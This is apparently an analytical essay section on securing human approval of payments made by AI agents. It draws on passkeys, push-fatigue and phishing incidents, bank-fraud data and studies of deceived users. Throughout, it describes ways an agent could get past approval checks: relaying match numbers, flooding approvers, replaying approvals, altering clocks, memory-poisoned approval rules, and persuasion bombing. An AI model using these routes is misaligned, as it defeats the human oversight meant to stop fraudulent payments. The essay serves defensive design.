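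1. The gateway generates a fresh challenge and sends it to the page.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator and adds the page's *origin*, which is essentially its web address.
3. The authenticator asks for a fingerprint or similar gesture, then signs its own data together with a hash of the challenge and the origin.
4. The gateway checks the signature, the challenge and the origin.

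The agent could send the approver a link to approvals-example.net, a copy of the approval page that forwards the gateway's real challenge. The phone has no passkey for that address, so it can't respond to the challenge, even if the approver doesn't notice that the address is wrong. A one-time code doesn't protect against this because the approver can type it into any page.

The protection depends on the browser reporting the correct origin. An agent that controls the browser can make it report approvals.example, which is another reason to approve on a device the agent can't reach. Naming the site is also weaker than naming the connection if an attacker can impersonate the site completely. The FIDO Alliance's *Tech Note Token Binding* gives the example of an attacker who redirects a site's traffic and has a valid certificate for its name. Token Binding would detect this attack. WebAuthn had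 an optional field for Token Binding data, but the field is of little use now that browsers have dropped Token Binding.

WebAuthn also does little to inform the person who signs. In W3C's example of a sign-in, a phone shows a menu of accounts and some information about the site that is asking. That prompt would look the same for 90 euros of printer paper as for a 48,600-euro payment to a supplier. Authenticators without a screen rely on the computer to show even this much. Abadi and Needham had warned more generally that someone who signs the hash of a message may never have seen the message, so the signature doesn't prove that they knew its contents.

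Letting staff use the same passkey to sign in and to approve payments adds another risk. Someone who compromised the company's sign-in page could present a payment challenge as an ordinary sign-in, and the phone would show the same prompt either way. Abadi and Needham recommend that a recipient be able to tell which protocol a message belongs to. The person signing also needs to be able to tell, so approvals should have their own passkey and their own web address.

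### What an approval should name

By Abadi and Needham's test, the approval of the supplier payment should amount to a sentence like this: "In answer to request 7F3A from the accounts agent in this session, I authorise the company's payments gateway to pay 48,600 euros once to the full account number shown, before 16:53." The amount and the account define the payment. The other details, several of which the action record already contains, prevent someone from using the approval in the wrong context:

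| Field | Supplier payment | False use it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting agent | Accounts agent | The e-mail assistant, which has read the impostor's message, requests the payment itself, and the approver assumes that the accounts agent has checked it |
| Session | This afternoon's invoice run | An agent misled by a planted instruction in another session picks up the approval and uses it there |
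| Executing service | The main payments gateway | Someone presents the approval to the backup gateway as well, which has no record of its use and pays again |
| Request identifier | 7F3A | The agent submits the payment twice after a timeout, and one signature releases both requests |
| Expiry | 16:53 | The agent holds back the approval and uses it on Friday, after the supplier has reported the fraud |

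The signed message should also include the approver's decision. If the approver's device signs both approvals and refusals, but the signatures cover only the request, the agent could present a refusal as an approval.

The gateway must fill in these fields from what it can verify. An agent's name is useful only if it comes from the credential the agent used to connect. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent was fooled by a display name. The origin in a passkey signature identifies the executing service only if the main and backup gateways have different addresses. If they share an address, the record should name the gateway explicitly, or both gateways should share a single list of used approvals.

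Expiry times depend on clocks, and Abadi and Needham point out that when a protocol relies on the time of day, everyone has to trust whatever sets the clocks. If the accounts agent administers the server that the gateway runs on, it could turn the clock back to 16:45 and revive an expired approval. Abadi and Needham also warn that a machine with a fast clock puts a future time on its requests, so an attacker can save one and replay it when that time arrives. The gateway should therefore use a single clock of its own to issue and check expiry times. It should also keep its list of used approvals for longer than any approval can remain valid.

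### Push approval and number matching

Many companies' sign-in apps still use approvals that contain little more than "yes". The phone shows a notification that someone is signing in, and the user taps "approve" or "deny". An "approve" tap is fresh and comes from the right person's phone, but it doesn't show that this person started the sign-in.

An attacker used this weakness to get into Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request until the contractor accepted one. Security specialists call this push fatigue. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, so an attacker with the passwords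 of 1,000 employees could expect about ten acceptances after sending each employee a single request.

The industry responded with number matching. The sign-in screen shows a short number, which the user has to type into the app. A user who didn't start the sign-in can't see the number. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended number matching in October 2022 as a stopgap for organisations that couldn't yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in, and Microsoft made it compulsory for push requests in its own app in May 2023. NIST's current rules also require the user to transfer a code between the two devices.

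It is hard to find good public figures on how many unwanted approvals number matching has prevented, but a rough calculation suggests that it greatly reduces careless ones. A random guess at a two-digit number is right about 1% of the time, so if 1% of users responded to an unexpected request and all of them guessed, about one request in 10,000 would succeed. The calculation leaves out attackers who tell the user the number. Someone claiming to be the Uber attacker told security researchers that they had also messaged the contractor, posing as Uber's IT staff. An attacker who could do that could have included the number in the same message.

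An agent can do so much more easily, because the number may appear in its own chat window, which the approver reads all day. The agent can write "enter 47 to finish the invoice run", and the phone will accept 47. The match shows only that the approver has read a message from the agent. The gateway could display the number on a screen outside the agent's control, but then it might as well display the payment there.

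Number matching still has some value if the agent can neither see the number nor message the approver, for example when an agent works overnight and an employee starts its payment run from a separate console. For most agents, it is better to have the approver open the gateway's page on their phone, read the action record and sign with a passkey.

Fresh challenges don't solve the problem of approver fatigue. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded a modelled human approver with requests got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time, even though ASU tied every approval to a fresh challenge and an exact action and limited the number of requests.

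### Genuine messages with false contents

Lowe's repaired protocol protects A from being mistaken about who is at the other end. If A knowingly opens a session with the intruder, the protocol correctly assures A that the intruder sent every message, but it doesn't stop A from believing what the intruder writes. Abadi and Needham note that protocol designers usually assume both participants honestly want a secure connection, and they ask designers to state such assumptions openly. They add that the reasons for trusting a participant come from judgement and policy rather than logic.

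The accounts agent's claim about the supplier's new bank originally came from an e-mail and depends on this kind of trust. The company could require a digital signature on that e-mail. A valid signature from the supplier's mail server would show that the message came through the supplier's mail system, but an intruder who had taken over an employee's mailbox there could also send a message with a valid signature.

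## Learn from phishing-resistant sign-in

Companies have required staff to sign in with security keys, the physical forerunners of passkeys, since at least 2017. Like a passkey, a security key works only with the genuine site. The evidence from their use is encouraging, although much of it comes from companies describing their own success. It also shows that attackers who couldn't get past the keys looked for other ways into the same accounts. Most of those ways exist in approval systems too.

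### Security keys at Google

In early 2017, Google began requiring all employees to use security keys instead of passwords and one-time codes. In July 2018, it told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since the change.

A Google spokesperson said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", which leaves out any that nobody noticed. Google also gave no comparable figure for the years when its staff typed codes. The result is impressive for a company that attackers target constantly, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the keys.

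### Google's study of sign-in challenges

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, provide better measurements. They studied the extra checks that Google makes when a sign-in looks suspicious. Looking back at more than 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts between February and May 2018, they counted how often the attacker failed to pass the check:

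| Check | Automated attempts (300,000) | Bulk phishing (50,867) | Targeted attacks (453) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Only two attempts, both failed |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | No figure |
| Code to a backup e-mail address | 100% | 92% (±3) | No figure |
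| Naming the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% (±28) | 10% | No figure |

The figures in brackets are margins of error in percentage points, omitted where they are two points or less.

People often quote the 100% figure for security keys without its margin of error. That margin, 28 points, implies only about a dozen phishing attempts. Even if one attempt in ten could get past a key, there would be about a 28% chance that all twelve attempts would fail.

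The comparison wasn't controlled either. Google's software chose the strongest check that each account allowed, so people with security keys may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also counted a check as successful when the attacker skipped it to try another, as phishers did with 45% of phone prompts. Across all its checks, Google blocked 92% of attacks that began with phishing.

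It makes sense that security keys rank above typed codes, since attackers can relay the codes. The gap between text messages and phone prompts is also relevant to approvals. Phishers got past 4% of the text-message checks and 1% of the prompts. Doerfler and colleagues think the prompts did better because they showed the type and location of the device signing in, while the text messages contained only a code. They also mention other possible causes, such as text-message codes staying valid for longer.

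The study also included a randomised experiment, which measured inconvenience rather than security. In the summer of 2017, Google showed randomly chosen checks during 300,000 sign-ins from familiar devices or networks. Only 35% of people passed the phone prompt and 45% the text-message code. Those rates probably understate how many people could have passed, since they could skip the check after five seconds and were signed in whatever they answered. But Google (2019) describes an experiment in which 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged. An approval system that depends on one phone will therefore fail quite often for ordinary reasons.

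### Cloudflare and Twilio

In July 2022, two companies with different sign-in methods faced the same phishing campaign. On 20 July, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages within a minute of each other. The messages linked to a copy of Cloudflare's sign-in page, at an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately sent the attackers any password entered and could also ask for a one-time code, which they could have used before it expired.

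According to Cloudflare (2022), three employees entered their passwords, and the attackers then tried to sign in but couldn't get past the security keys that every employee has to use. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) also reports that at least three employees fell for the scam, based on the credentials the attackers had collected, so Cloudflare isn't the only source for that number.

Twilio, which provides messaging services to businesses, did worse. Some employees entered their credentials on fake pages, and the attackers used them to reach internal tools. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attack affected 209 of its more than 270,000 customers and 93 of the about 75 million users of its authenticator app, Authy. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the intruders on 9 August. It then issued security keys to all its employees.

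This comparison is about as close to a natural experiment as the public record offers, but it has only one company on each side. Cloudflare also reacted quickly. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and two minutes later the security team had confirmed that company devices could no longer reach the fake page. The keys made three stolen passwords useless, but they would have helped less if an employee had installed the remote-control software that the page also offered.

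Cloudflare credits part of its response to a blame-free culture. It did not reprimand the three employees, and more than 90% of reports to its security team turn out to be false alarms. A company that approves payments could adopt the same attitude, so that an approver who realises at 16:45 that they signed the wrong thing at 16:40 is willing to say so at once, while the bank may still be able to stop the payment.

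### Adoption and recent figures

The US Department of Agriculture shows that a large organisation can adopt phishing-resistant sign-in even for staff who can't use the standard federal smart card. CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, published in November 2024, describes how the department replaced these workers' passwords. Some were seasonal workers who didn't qualify for a card, and some worked in laboratories where decontamination would destroy it. About 40,000 users had registered, in a department with more than 130,000 employees. By adding the new method to its central sign-in system, the department covered more than 600 applications at once. CISA does not report how many accounts attackers compromised before or after the change.

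More recent figures tend to cover either attacks or adoption. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) states that multi-factor sign-in can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, and recommends phishing-resistant methods. But most of those attacks are crude. The security firm SOCRadar, summarizing the same research, puts password guessing at over 97% of identity attacks. Suppose a second factor stops all 97 guessing attempts in every 100 attacks, and two of the other three attacks. It then blocks 99% of attacks, yet a third of the more skilled ones succeed. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show how much better passkeys are than typed codes, or how well either protects an accounts department that an attacker has singled out.

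Microsoft (2026) still ranks phishing-resistant sign-in and passkeys among the best safeguards, but adoption is uneven. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) cites data from the password manager Dashlane showing that passkey sign-ins doubled from a low level. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still signed in to work with passwords. Yubico and Okta, which ran the survey, both sell alternatives to passwords.

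*Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits* (Muncaster, 2026) cites data from the British service Report Fraud showing that criminals' revenue from account takeover rose 417% in a year. None of these figures compares similar accounts with and without passkeys, so the 2018 data are still the most informative about how the methods rank.

One reader of the 2018 article about Google objected that security keys would only push attackers towards other weaknesses, such as enrolment and lost devices. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, agreed that keys don't stop every attack, but asked whether that made them not worth using. Later attacks showed that both were right.

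### Weaker ways into the same account

Most services keep a second way to sign in for people who can't use the first, and an attacker can choose it. In Google's data, the weakest fallback question stopped only 10% of phishing attempts. In *Passkey Attacks*, a post for a security vendor, Arslan (2026) reports that 68% of organisations deploy passkeys and 28% have given up passwords entirely. If those figures are even roughly right, many organisations still offer a weaker way to sign in alongside passkeys.

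In 2018, Google did not let anyone who failed a check use a weaker kind instead. It accepted that a legitimate user might have to wait until they were back at a familiar device. An approval gateway should follow the same rule, especially when time is short. If the approver's phone can't sign, the gateway may offer another enrolled device of equal strength, but it should never offer an e-mailed link or a "yes" in the chat. This rule matters more with agents because an agent may be able to cause the failure. If it can block messages to the approval app, it can make the app look broken and then suggest the e-mailed link.

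A service can also weaken passkeys by skipping a check. A passkey normally counts as two factors because the phone checks its owner's fingerprint, face or PIN before signing, and reports this in a flag. Olshtein (2026) found in *Pass the Passkey* that some services never check the flag, which reduces the passkey to a single factor. A gateway with this flaw might accept a payment approval from someone who has the approver's phone but not their fingerprint. Auditors can test for this by sending the gateway a signature without the flag, which it should refuse.

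### Device codes

Televisions and meeting-room screens often have no keyboard, so some services let people sign them in from a phone. The screen shows a short code, which the owner enters on the service's genuine website. Device-code phishing works because the code doesn't identify whose device it belongs to. An attacker sends the victim a code from the attacker's own device. The victim signs in at the right address, perhaps with a passkey, and gives that device access to their account.

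In its report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft listed the technique among attackers' new access methods and traced 28% of the breaches it investigated to phishing or social engineering. In February 2025, Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2372 that had been using device codes against governments and companies in several regions since August 2024.

A passkey's check of the web address can't prevent this, because the address is correct. For approvals, the agent making a request shouldn't be able to choose which request the approver answers, such as by handing over a code or link that selects it. Instead, the approver should open the app and see every pending request, each with the name of the agent that made it. The company can also turn off device-code sign-in for any account that can reach the gateway.

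### Help desks and new keys

In September 2023, attackers disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos, reportedly after fooling a help desk by posing as an employee. MGM estimated the cost at about $100 million. In April 2025, attackers broke into the British retailer Marks and Spencer, which stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that the attackers had used a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. According to press reports, the attack involved a password reset.

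Help desks are vulnerable because their job is to restore access for people who are locked out, and a caller can learn the answers to most of the questions they ask. Shortly before the MGM attack, the identity company Okta warned that callers were persuading help desks to remove all second factors from the accounts of users with high-level access. After such a reset, even a strong original key no longer protects the account.

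So replacing an approver's key should be at least as hard as approving the largest payment the key can release. The help desk can suspend a key, since a suspended key can't release money, but restoring approval rights should require two people who know the approver and see them in person. AI agents that handle password resets should have no access to approvers' keys.

Backing up a passkey can undermine this. Some phones copy passkeys to the owner's Apple or Google account so that a replacement phone can restore them. Anyone who takes over that account may be able to restore the passkey too, and the company doesn't control how Apple or Google verifies customers. For large payments, a key that can't leave the device is safer, but the company then has to enrol a spare in advance in case the device is lost.

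Attackers can also add their own key to a victim's account. At Twilio, the intruders registered extra devices on the accounts of all 93 affected Authy users. Authy accounts could accept new devices while the "Allow Multi-device" setting was on. Twilio advised users to add a backup device and then turn the setting off.

Enrolment of approval keys should stay closed except when someone deliberately opens it. To add a key, an approver should sign with an existing one, and the gateway should notify their other devices and a second person. It could also wait a day before letting the new key approve a large payment or a new payee, which gives the real approver time to object. The Agriculture Department connected the issue and removal of credentials to its personnel system, so that people lost access when they left their jobs. A gateway can do the same if no agent can edit the personnel records.

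### Stolen sessions

An attacker who steals a session token can use the account without signing in, because the owner has already signed in. In October 2023, Okta disclosed that an intruder had copied files from its customer support system, some of which contained session tokens. The breach affected 134 customers, and the intruder took over sessions at five of them. One was Cloudflare, whose security keys had stopped a phishing attack the year before. Cloudflare contained the intrusion but failed to replace four of the stolen credentials, and in November the intruder used them to reach its internal wiki and source code.

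Requiring a new signature for each payment removes most of the value of a stolen approval session. But designers sometimes leave account settings without the same protection. If an open session is enough to raise a spending limit, add a key or change the approver's phone number, an agent working in the approver's browser can make the change first and have its payment approved later. Each of these changes needs its own signature and action record.

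Cloudflare and Twilio both reset the affected employees' passwords and ended their open sessions. A gateway needs the same ability, and a list of every token and standing permission connected to an approver, so that nobody has to remember them in an emergency.

### A lost phone at 16:00

Suppose the approver leaves their phone in a taxi at 16:00, an hour before the supplier's penalty is supposedly due. Everyone involved now has an understandable reason to bend the rules. The help desk could e-mail an approval link, which the agent might read, or enrol a new phone after a short call. A fraudster calling the help desk would tell the same story of a lost phone and a 17:00 deadline.

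With the duties above in place, the hour might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05 | The approver borrows a phone and reports the loss. The help desk suspends the missing phone's key without asking for much proof. | A false report can delay a payment but can't release one |
| 16:06 | The gateway ends the approver's sessions, cancels pending requests and lists anything signed since they last had the phone. | Someone may have used the phone before the report |
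| 16:20 | The approver collects a spare phone from the office safe. The company enrolled it months ago and tests it every quarter. | The spare has the same display and fingerprint check as the lost phone |
| 16:38 | The agent's request arrives on the spare phone, with the warning about account 9032. | The approver sees everything they would have seen before |
| If the spare fails | A deputy with their own enrolled phone reviews the request. | The deputy faces the same checks |
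| If there is no deputy | The payment waits, and the approver recovers access in person. | A late payment costs less than a stolen one |

The spare has to be set up in advance because recovery is slow. In a study by Doerfler and colleagues, only about half of account recovery attempts succeeded in the same session, although 94% of users got back in within a week. People are also bad at keeping paper backups. Only about 7% of users supplied a printed code when Google asked for one during recovery.

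If the penalty for paying late is 2% of the invoice, waiting costs 972 euros, while paying through a weaker channel risks the full 48,600 euros. Ignoring any money the bank could recover, the weaker channel is worth using only if the chance of fraud is below about 2%. It is hard to believe the chance is that low for a first payment to a new account, with an urgent deadline and an approver who has just lost their phone. A much larger penalty would raise that threshold, which is a good reason to appoint a deputy, but it wouldn't make the e-mailed link any safer.

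### How far the record applies to approvals

Sign-in has one right answer, the genuine site, and a machine can check it. Three Cloudflare employees, about one in 25 of those known to have received a phishing message, entered their passwords on a fake page. This did no harm because the security key's response didn't depend on whether they believed the page was real. But a passkey doesn't protect an approver who believes a false reason for a payment. Nobody knows how often approvers would make this kind of mistake, but each mistake would send real money.

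The success rates for security keys are therefore good evidence that a fake page won't capture an approver's signature, but they don't show how many harmful payments a gateway will prevent. *Authentication does not equal authorization* (White, 2026) makes the same distinction for passkeys, which confirm who logged in but not what that person intended.

Sellers of security keys are now moving from sign-in to approvals. In July 2026 Yubico released firmware that lets its keys sign individual actions. A press report on the FIDO Alliance's website describes a touch on the key as proof that a human "consciously authorized that specific action". That claim is too strong for a key without a screen, because the key can't show the user which action they are approving.

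The failures of phishing-resistant sign-in apply to agent approvals more readily than its successes do. A help desk or an open session is as dangerous for an account used to approve payments as for one used to read e-mail, and an agent may already know the company's deadlines, staff and procedures. Microsoft (2026) provides some direct evidence from agents. It reports that its red team, which attacks systems to test them, saw approval prompts ignored, or bypassed through a policy stored in an agent's poisoned memory. In the second case, an attacker could change the rule about when to ask for approval. The gateway should hold that rule, so that nothing written to the agent's memory can create an exception.

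Device-code phishing is the sign-in failure most like a deceived approval. The right person uses a working passkey on the genuine site, and is protected only if they recognise that they didn't start the request. Many companies can avoid this problem by turning device codes off, but suppliers will still sometimes change banks, so someone has to find out whether this supplier did.

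## Check the reasons given for the action

Banks have dealt with payment requests like this one for years and publish figures on the results. In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives a customer into making a payment. The customer is genuine and the bank carries out what the customer approved, but the reason for paying is false.

### Strong authentication and manipulated payers

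European law requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. The customer has to present two independent factors, such as a PIN and a phone, and for online payments the resulting code is valid for one amount and payee. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), a joint publication of the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares fraud with and without this protection in the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024:

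| Payment | Overall fraud rate by value | Rate without strong authentication, compared with the rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Card, within the EEA | 0.033% for all cards | Twice as high |
| Card, to a recipient outside the EEA | 0.033% for all cards | Three times as high by value, four times by number of payments |
| Credit transfer | 0.001% | Lower |

The odd result for credit transfers may arise partly because banks often skip strong authentication for transfers that fraudsters rarely target, such as those between a customer's own accounts, and require it for larger or riskier ones. The EBA and ECB also suggest that fraudsters now aim at authenticated transfers instead of trying to bypass authentication.

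The breakdown by type of fraud supports this. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Because the total also grew by 24%, to 2.5 billion euros, fraud by manipulation rose from roughly 1.3 billion to 1.85 billion euros, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly. With cards, by contrast, the fraudster still places the order in about 90% of fraud by value, often with stolen card details.

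The EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to prevent, but that manipulation of payers "will require additional and new mitigation approaches". Customers themselves bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud.

### Wrong account or dishonest payee

British figures show which lies work best. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), published by the banks' trade association, APP fraud cost customers £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. Losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by 5%. UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups:

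| | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's mistake | The money goes to someone other than the intended payee | The intended payee receives the money but is a fraudster |
| Main types | False invoices and bank details, impersonation of executives, banks or police | Purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams |
| Losses in 2025 | About £139 million | £437 million, up 35% in a year |
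| Share of APP losses | Just under a quarter, down from over half in 2020 | Just over three quarters |
| Equivalent for the accounts agent | An impostor supplies new bank details for a real supplier | The agent finds a cheap new supplier that takes a deposit and never delivers |

The request to pay account 9032 belongs in the first group. Losses from false invoices and bank details were £41.3 million, the lowest since 2020, so banks have had some success against this kind of deception. The second group is harder to stop. UK Finance observes that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead whatever the warnings, and checking the payee's identity reveals nothing wrong because the payee is who the victim thinks it is.

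The growth of the second group is a little uncertain because UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded.

### Checking the payee's name

Britain's main defence against redirected payments is Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, more than 320 organisations offer the check, and payers use it over two million times a day.

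Its effect is hard to quantify. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports that the first phase "curtailed the increase" in APP scams and reduced the fraudulent funds that participating firms received. That suggests scams kept growing, but more slowly. UK Finance's comparable figures start in 2020, the year the largest banks introduced the check, so there is no earlier baseline. Invoice fraud later fell, which is consistent with the check being useful, but banks also improved their warnings and fraud detection in those years.

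An independent evaluation doesn't settle the question either. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* describes the effect of making banks refund victims, but Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists name checks as outside the evaluation's scope.

*APP fraud Confirmation of Payee developments and trends*, a summary of the regulator's findings by the law firm TLT, reports that fraudsters have adapted by persuading customers to ignore a "no match" warning or by using an account whose name does match. Fraud also moved towards firms that had not yet introduced the check, which is indirect evidence that the check works.

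Banks in the euro area had to introduce a similar check by October 2025, so a gateway could obtain one for the supplier payment. A "no match" for account 9032 would be a good reason to stop, even if, according to the e-mail, payments now go to a parent company. A match would be weaker evidence, since a fraudster can open an account in a similar name. The gateway also has to take the supplier's name from the contract, because if the agent provides the name, it can provide the fraudster's, and the names will match.

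### Approving a correctly displayed transfer

Two German cases show how a false story can deceive people despite a good display. Both involved chipTAN, in which the customer puts a bank card into a small offline device with its own screen and keypad. The device calculates a code, called a TAN, that is valid only for the account and amount entered or shown on it.

In November 2020, a customer logged in to her bank from a computer infected with malware. A window asked her to make a "demo transfer" of several tens of thousands of euros to a Herr Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Doe. She found this strange and logged in again, but the window reappeared, and this time she entered a TAN (transaction authentication number). The malware used it to send 9,847.78 euros from her account. According to *Betrug beim Online-Banking („Pharming“)* (2022), a summary by Landgericht Koblenz, the regional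 court that heard the case, her TAN device had shown the real account number and amount. The court held that she had been grossly negligent and had to bear the loss, though its judgment was not yet final.

The other case reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (*XI ZR 20/24*, 2026). A tradesman's wife handled the payments for his business. In October 2020 she received a message that the TAN device needed to be "reconfigured", and she entered some personal and card details on a website linked from an e-mail. On Saturday a man called her, apparently from the bank's number. She typed the digits he dictated into the device and read the resulting codes back to him. He called again on Sunday to finish the process. Over the weekend, the fraudsters raised the account's daily limit twice and made four instant transfers totalling 39,454 euros.

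The digits were account numbers and amounts, and the device's screen labelled them as such. A bank employee demonstrated the procedure to the appeal court, which concluded that nobody could enter the numbers without being able to see what they were. The victim had typed in the details of each transfer herself, yet she believed she was configuring a device.

The judges treated the transfers as unauthorised even though the codes were valid, because neither the tradesman nor his wife had agreed to pay anyone. In principle, the bank therefore owed a refund. But it had a claim for the same sum because the wife had been grossly negligent in giving the codes to a caller, and the two claims cancelled out. The tradesman argued that the device should have shown the recipient's name as well. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the law did not require this, partly because customers who use the device as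 agreed can see the name in online banking.

A name on the device might have helped, but the Koblenz customer had already overlooked a real account number because she thought the transfer was a demonstration. In both cases the device displayed only facts, and the false story came through another channel. An approval gateway has the same weakness if the agent can send the approver a message saying that the next request is a test.

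### What people notice when an agent deceives them

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with compromised agents. Each participant completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering e-mail, and every task contained an attack. In the travel task, for instance, a tampered tool description made the agent inflate one company's price so that it would recommend another. After the three tasks, the researchers asked participants a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual.

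The researchers counted a "yes" or "unsure" as perceiving a risk. They also randomly assigned participants to one of three warnings:

| Warning | Perceived a risk |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, so the 8.6% measure is lenient. The 8.6% also applies only to people who saw the weakest warning. Elsewhere, the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, so the rates in the table are probably per task, not per person. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, and the difference between 20% and 25% may not be meaningful.

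Alerts helped most when participants could easily check the answer. In the web-search task, 9.8% of participants perceived a risk with the disclaimer and 50% with the alert. In the travel task, where they would have had to look up prices, the shares were 7.9% with the disclaimer and 15% with the alert. The improvement in the e-mail task was similarly small. A warning that the supplier's account is new may therefore do little unless it comes with an easy way to check the change.

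Participants who missed the attack often said that reminders or alerts made them trust the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system. In the two programming tasks, IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants did, perhaps because they concentrated on the quality of the code. Li and colleagues leave open whether experts in finance would make the same mistake.

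The study has three limits for approval design. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often the warnings would make people distrust an honest agent. It measured what people noticed, not whether they approved an action. It also didn't compare different reasons for the same request. Kodathala and colleagues removed the agent's explanation from an approval screen in their experiments, but their approvers were programs and language models.

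### Asking the agent for more reasons

A study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues suggests that asking the agent whether it is sure is a poor way for an approver to check a doubtful change of bank. As Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The consultants wrote 4,339 prompts, many of which challenged or probed the model's answers.

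GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, first by adding statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including appeals to its own credibility. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Walsh's account gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds, so the study tells us more about how GPT-4 argued than how well it persuaded. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may concede more readily. But an agent that concedes when challenged still hasn't provided independent evidence. If it has read a forged e-mail, it can repeat the false claims at length without intending to deceive anyone.

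The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and they advise companies to run "judge agents" that criticise other models' output. A judge agent might detect that nobody has contacted the supplier, but if it reads only the same e-mail, it cannot verify that the supplier changed banks.

### Split the explanation into claims

The remedies that follow are inferences from these frauds and studies, not findings from trials with human approvers. The first is to break the agent's explanation into statements that someone can check. For the supplier payment, the gateway might list four:

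| Claim | Is the payment wrong if the claim is false? | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier wants to be paid at account 9032 | Yes | The supplier, reached through contact details recorded before the request |
| Account 9032 is in the supplier's name | Probably | The bank's name check, using the name in the contract |
| The company owes 48,600 euros | Yes | Purchase order, delivery record and payment history |
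| A penalty falls due at 17:00 | No, but it affects how long the company can wait | The contract |

A fraudster needs only the first claim to be false. The invoice and the penalty can both be real, especially if the fraudster has been reading the supplier's e-mail. An approver who confirms only those two facts may feel reassured without having checked the claim that matters. Some participants in the study by Li and colleagues similarly checked the first few results and trusted the rest. The gateway should therefore require every essential claim to pass and treat a missing answer as a failure.

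The company, not the agent, should also decide which claims belong on the list for each type of action. An agent that writes its own list can leave out who owns the account.

### Get evidence the agent cannot write

The gateway can use the invoice number to retrieve the contract, purchase order and payment history itself. If the agent attaches these documents instead, it may choose an outdated contract or leave out a previous payment, even if it can't alter any of them.

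A source also has to be independent of the e-mail. Suppose the impostor sends a letter on the supplier's headed paper, answers a follow-up question from the same mailbox and provides a new telephone number. The approver appears to have three ways to check the request, but the impostor supplied all of them, as the impostors did with the video call at Arup.

The company should instead call a number it held before the change was requested. The appeal court in the chipTAN case likewise said the tradesman should have phoned the bank to check that the caller worked there. If the agent can edit supplier records, the gateway needs a history of changes to those records, because a number the agent entered last month is no more independent than one in today's message.

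A call is still not conclusive, because a fraudster may have diverted the supplier's telephone line or a dishonest employee may answer. For a very large payment, the approver could also check with a second person at the supplier.

### Ask for the account before showing it

People tend to check a number by reading it aloud and asking whether it is right, and a busy clerk at the supplier may simply agree. The gateway can prevent this by asking the approver for a fact before showing the agent's version:

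1. The gateway says that the supplier's bank details seem to have changed, but shows neither the new account nor the agent's explanation.
2. The approver calls the supplier on the number from the contract and asks which account it uses.
3. The approver enters the full account number that the supplier gives.
4. The gateway compares it with the action record. If the supplier gave 9032, the approver sees the complete payment and can sign. If the supplier gave 4417, the gateway holds the payment and reports a possible fraud.

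This turns a judgement about whether a story sounds plausible into a comparison that software can make. It also gives the approver something to do besides reading a warning.

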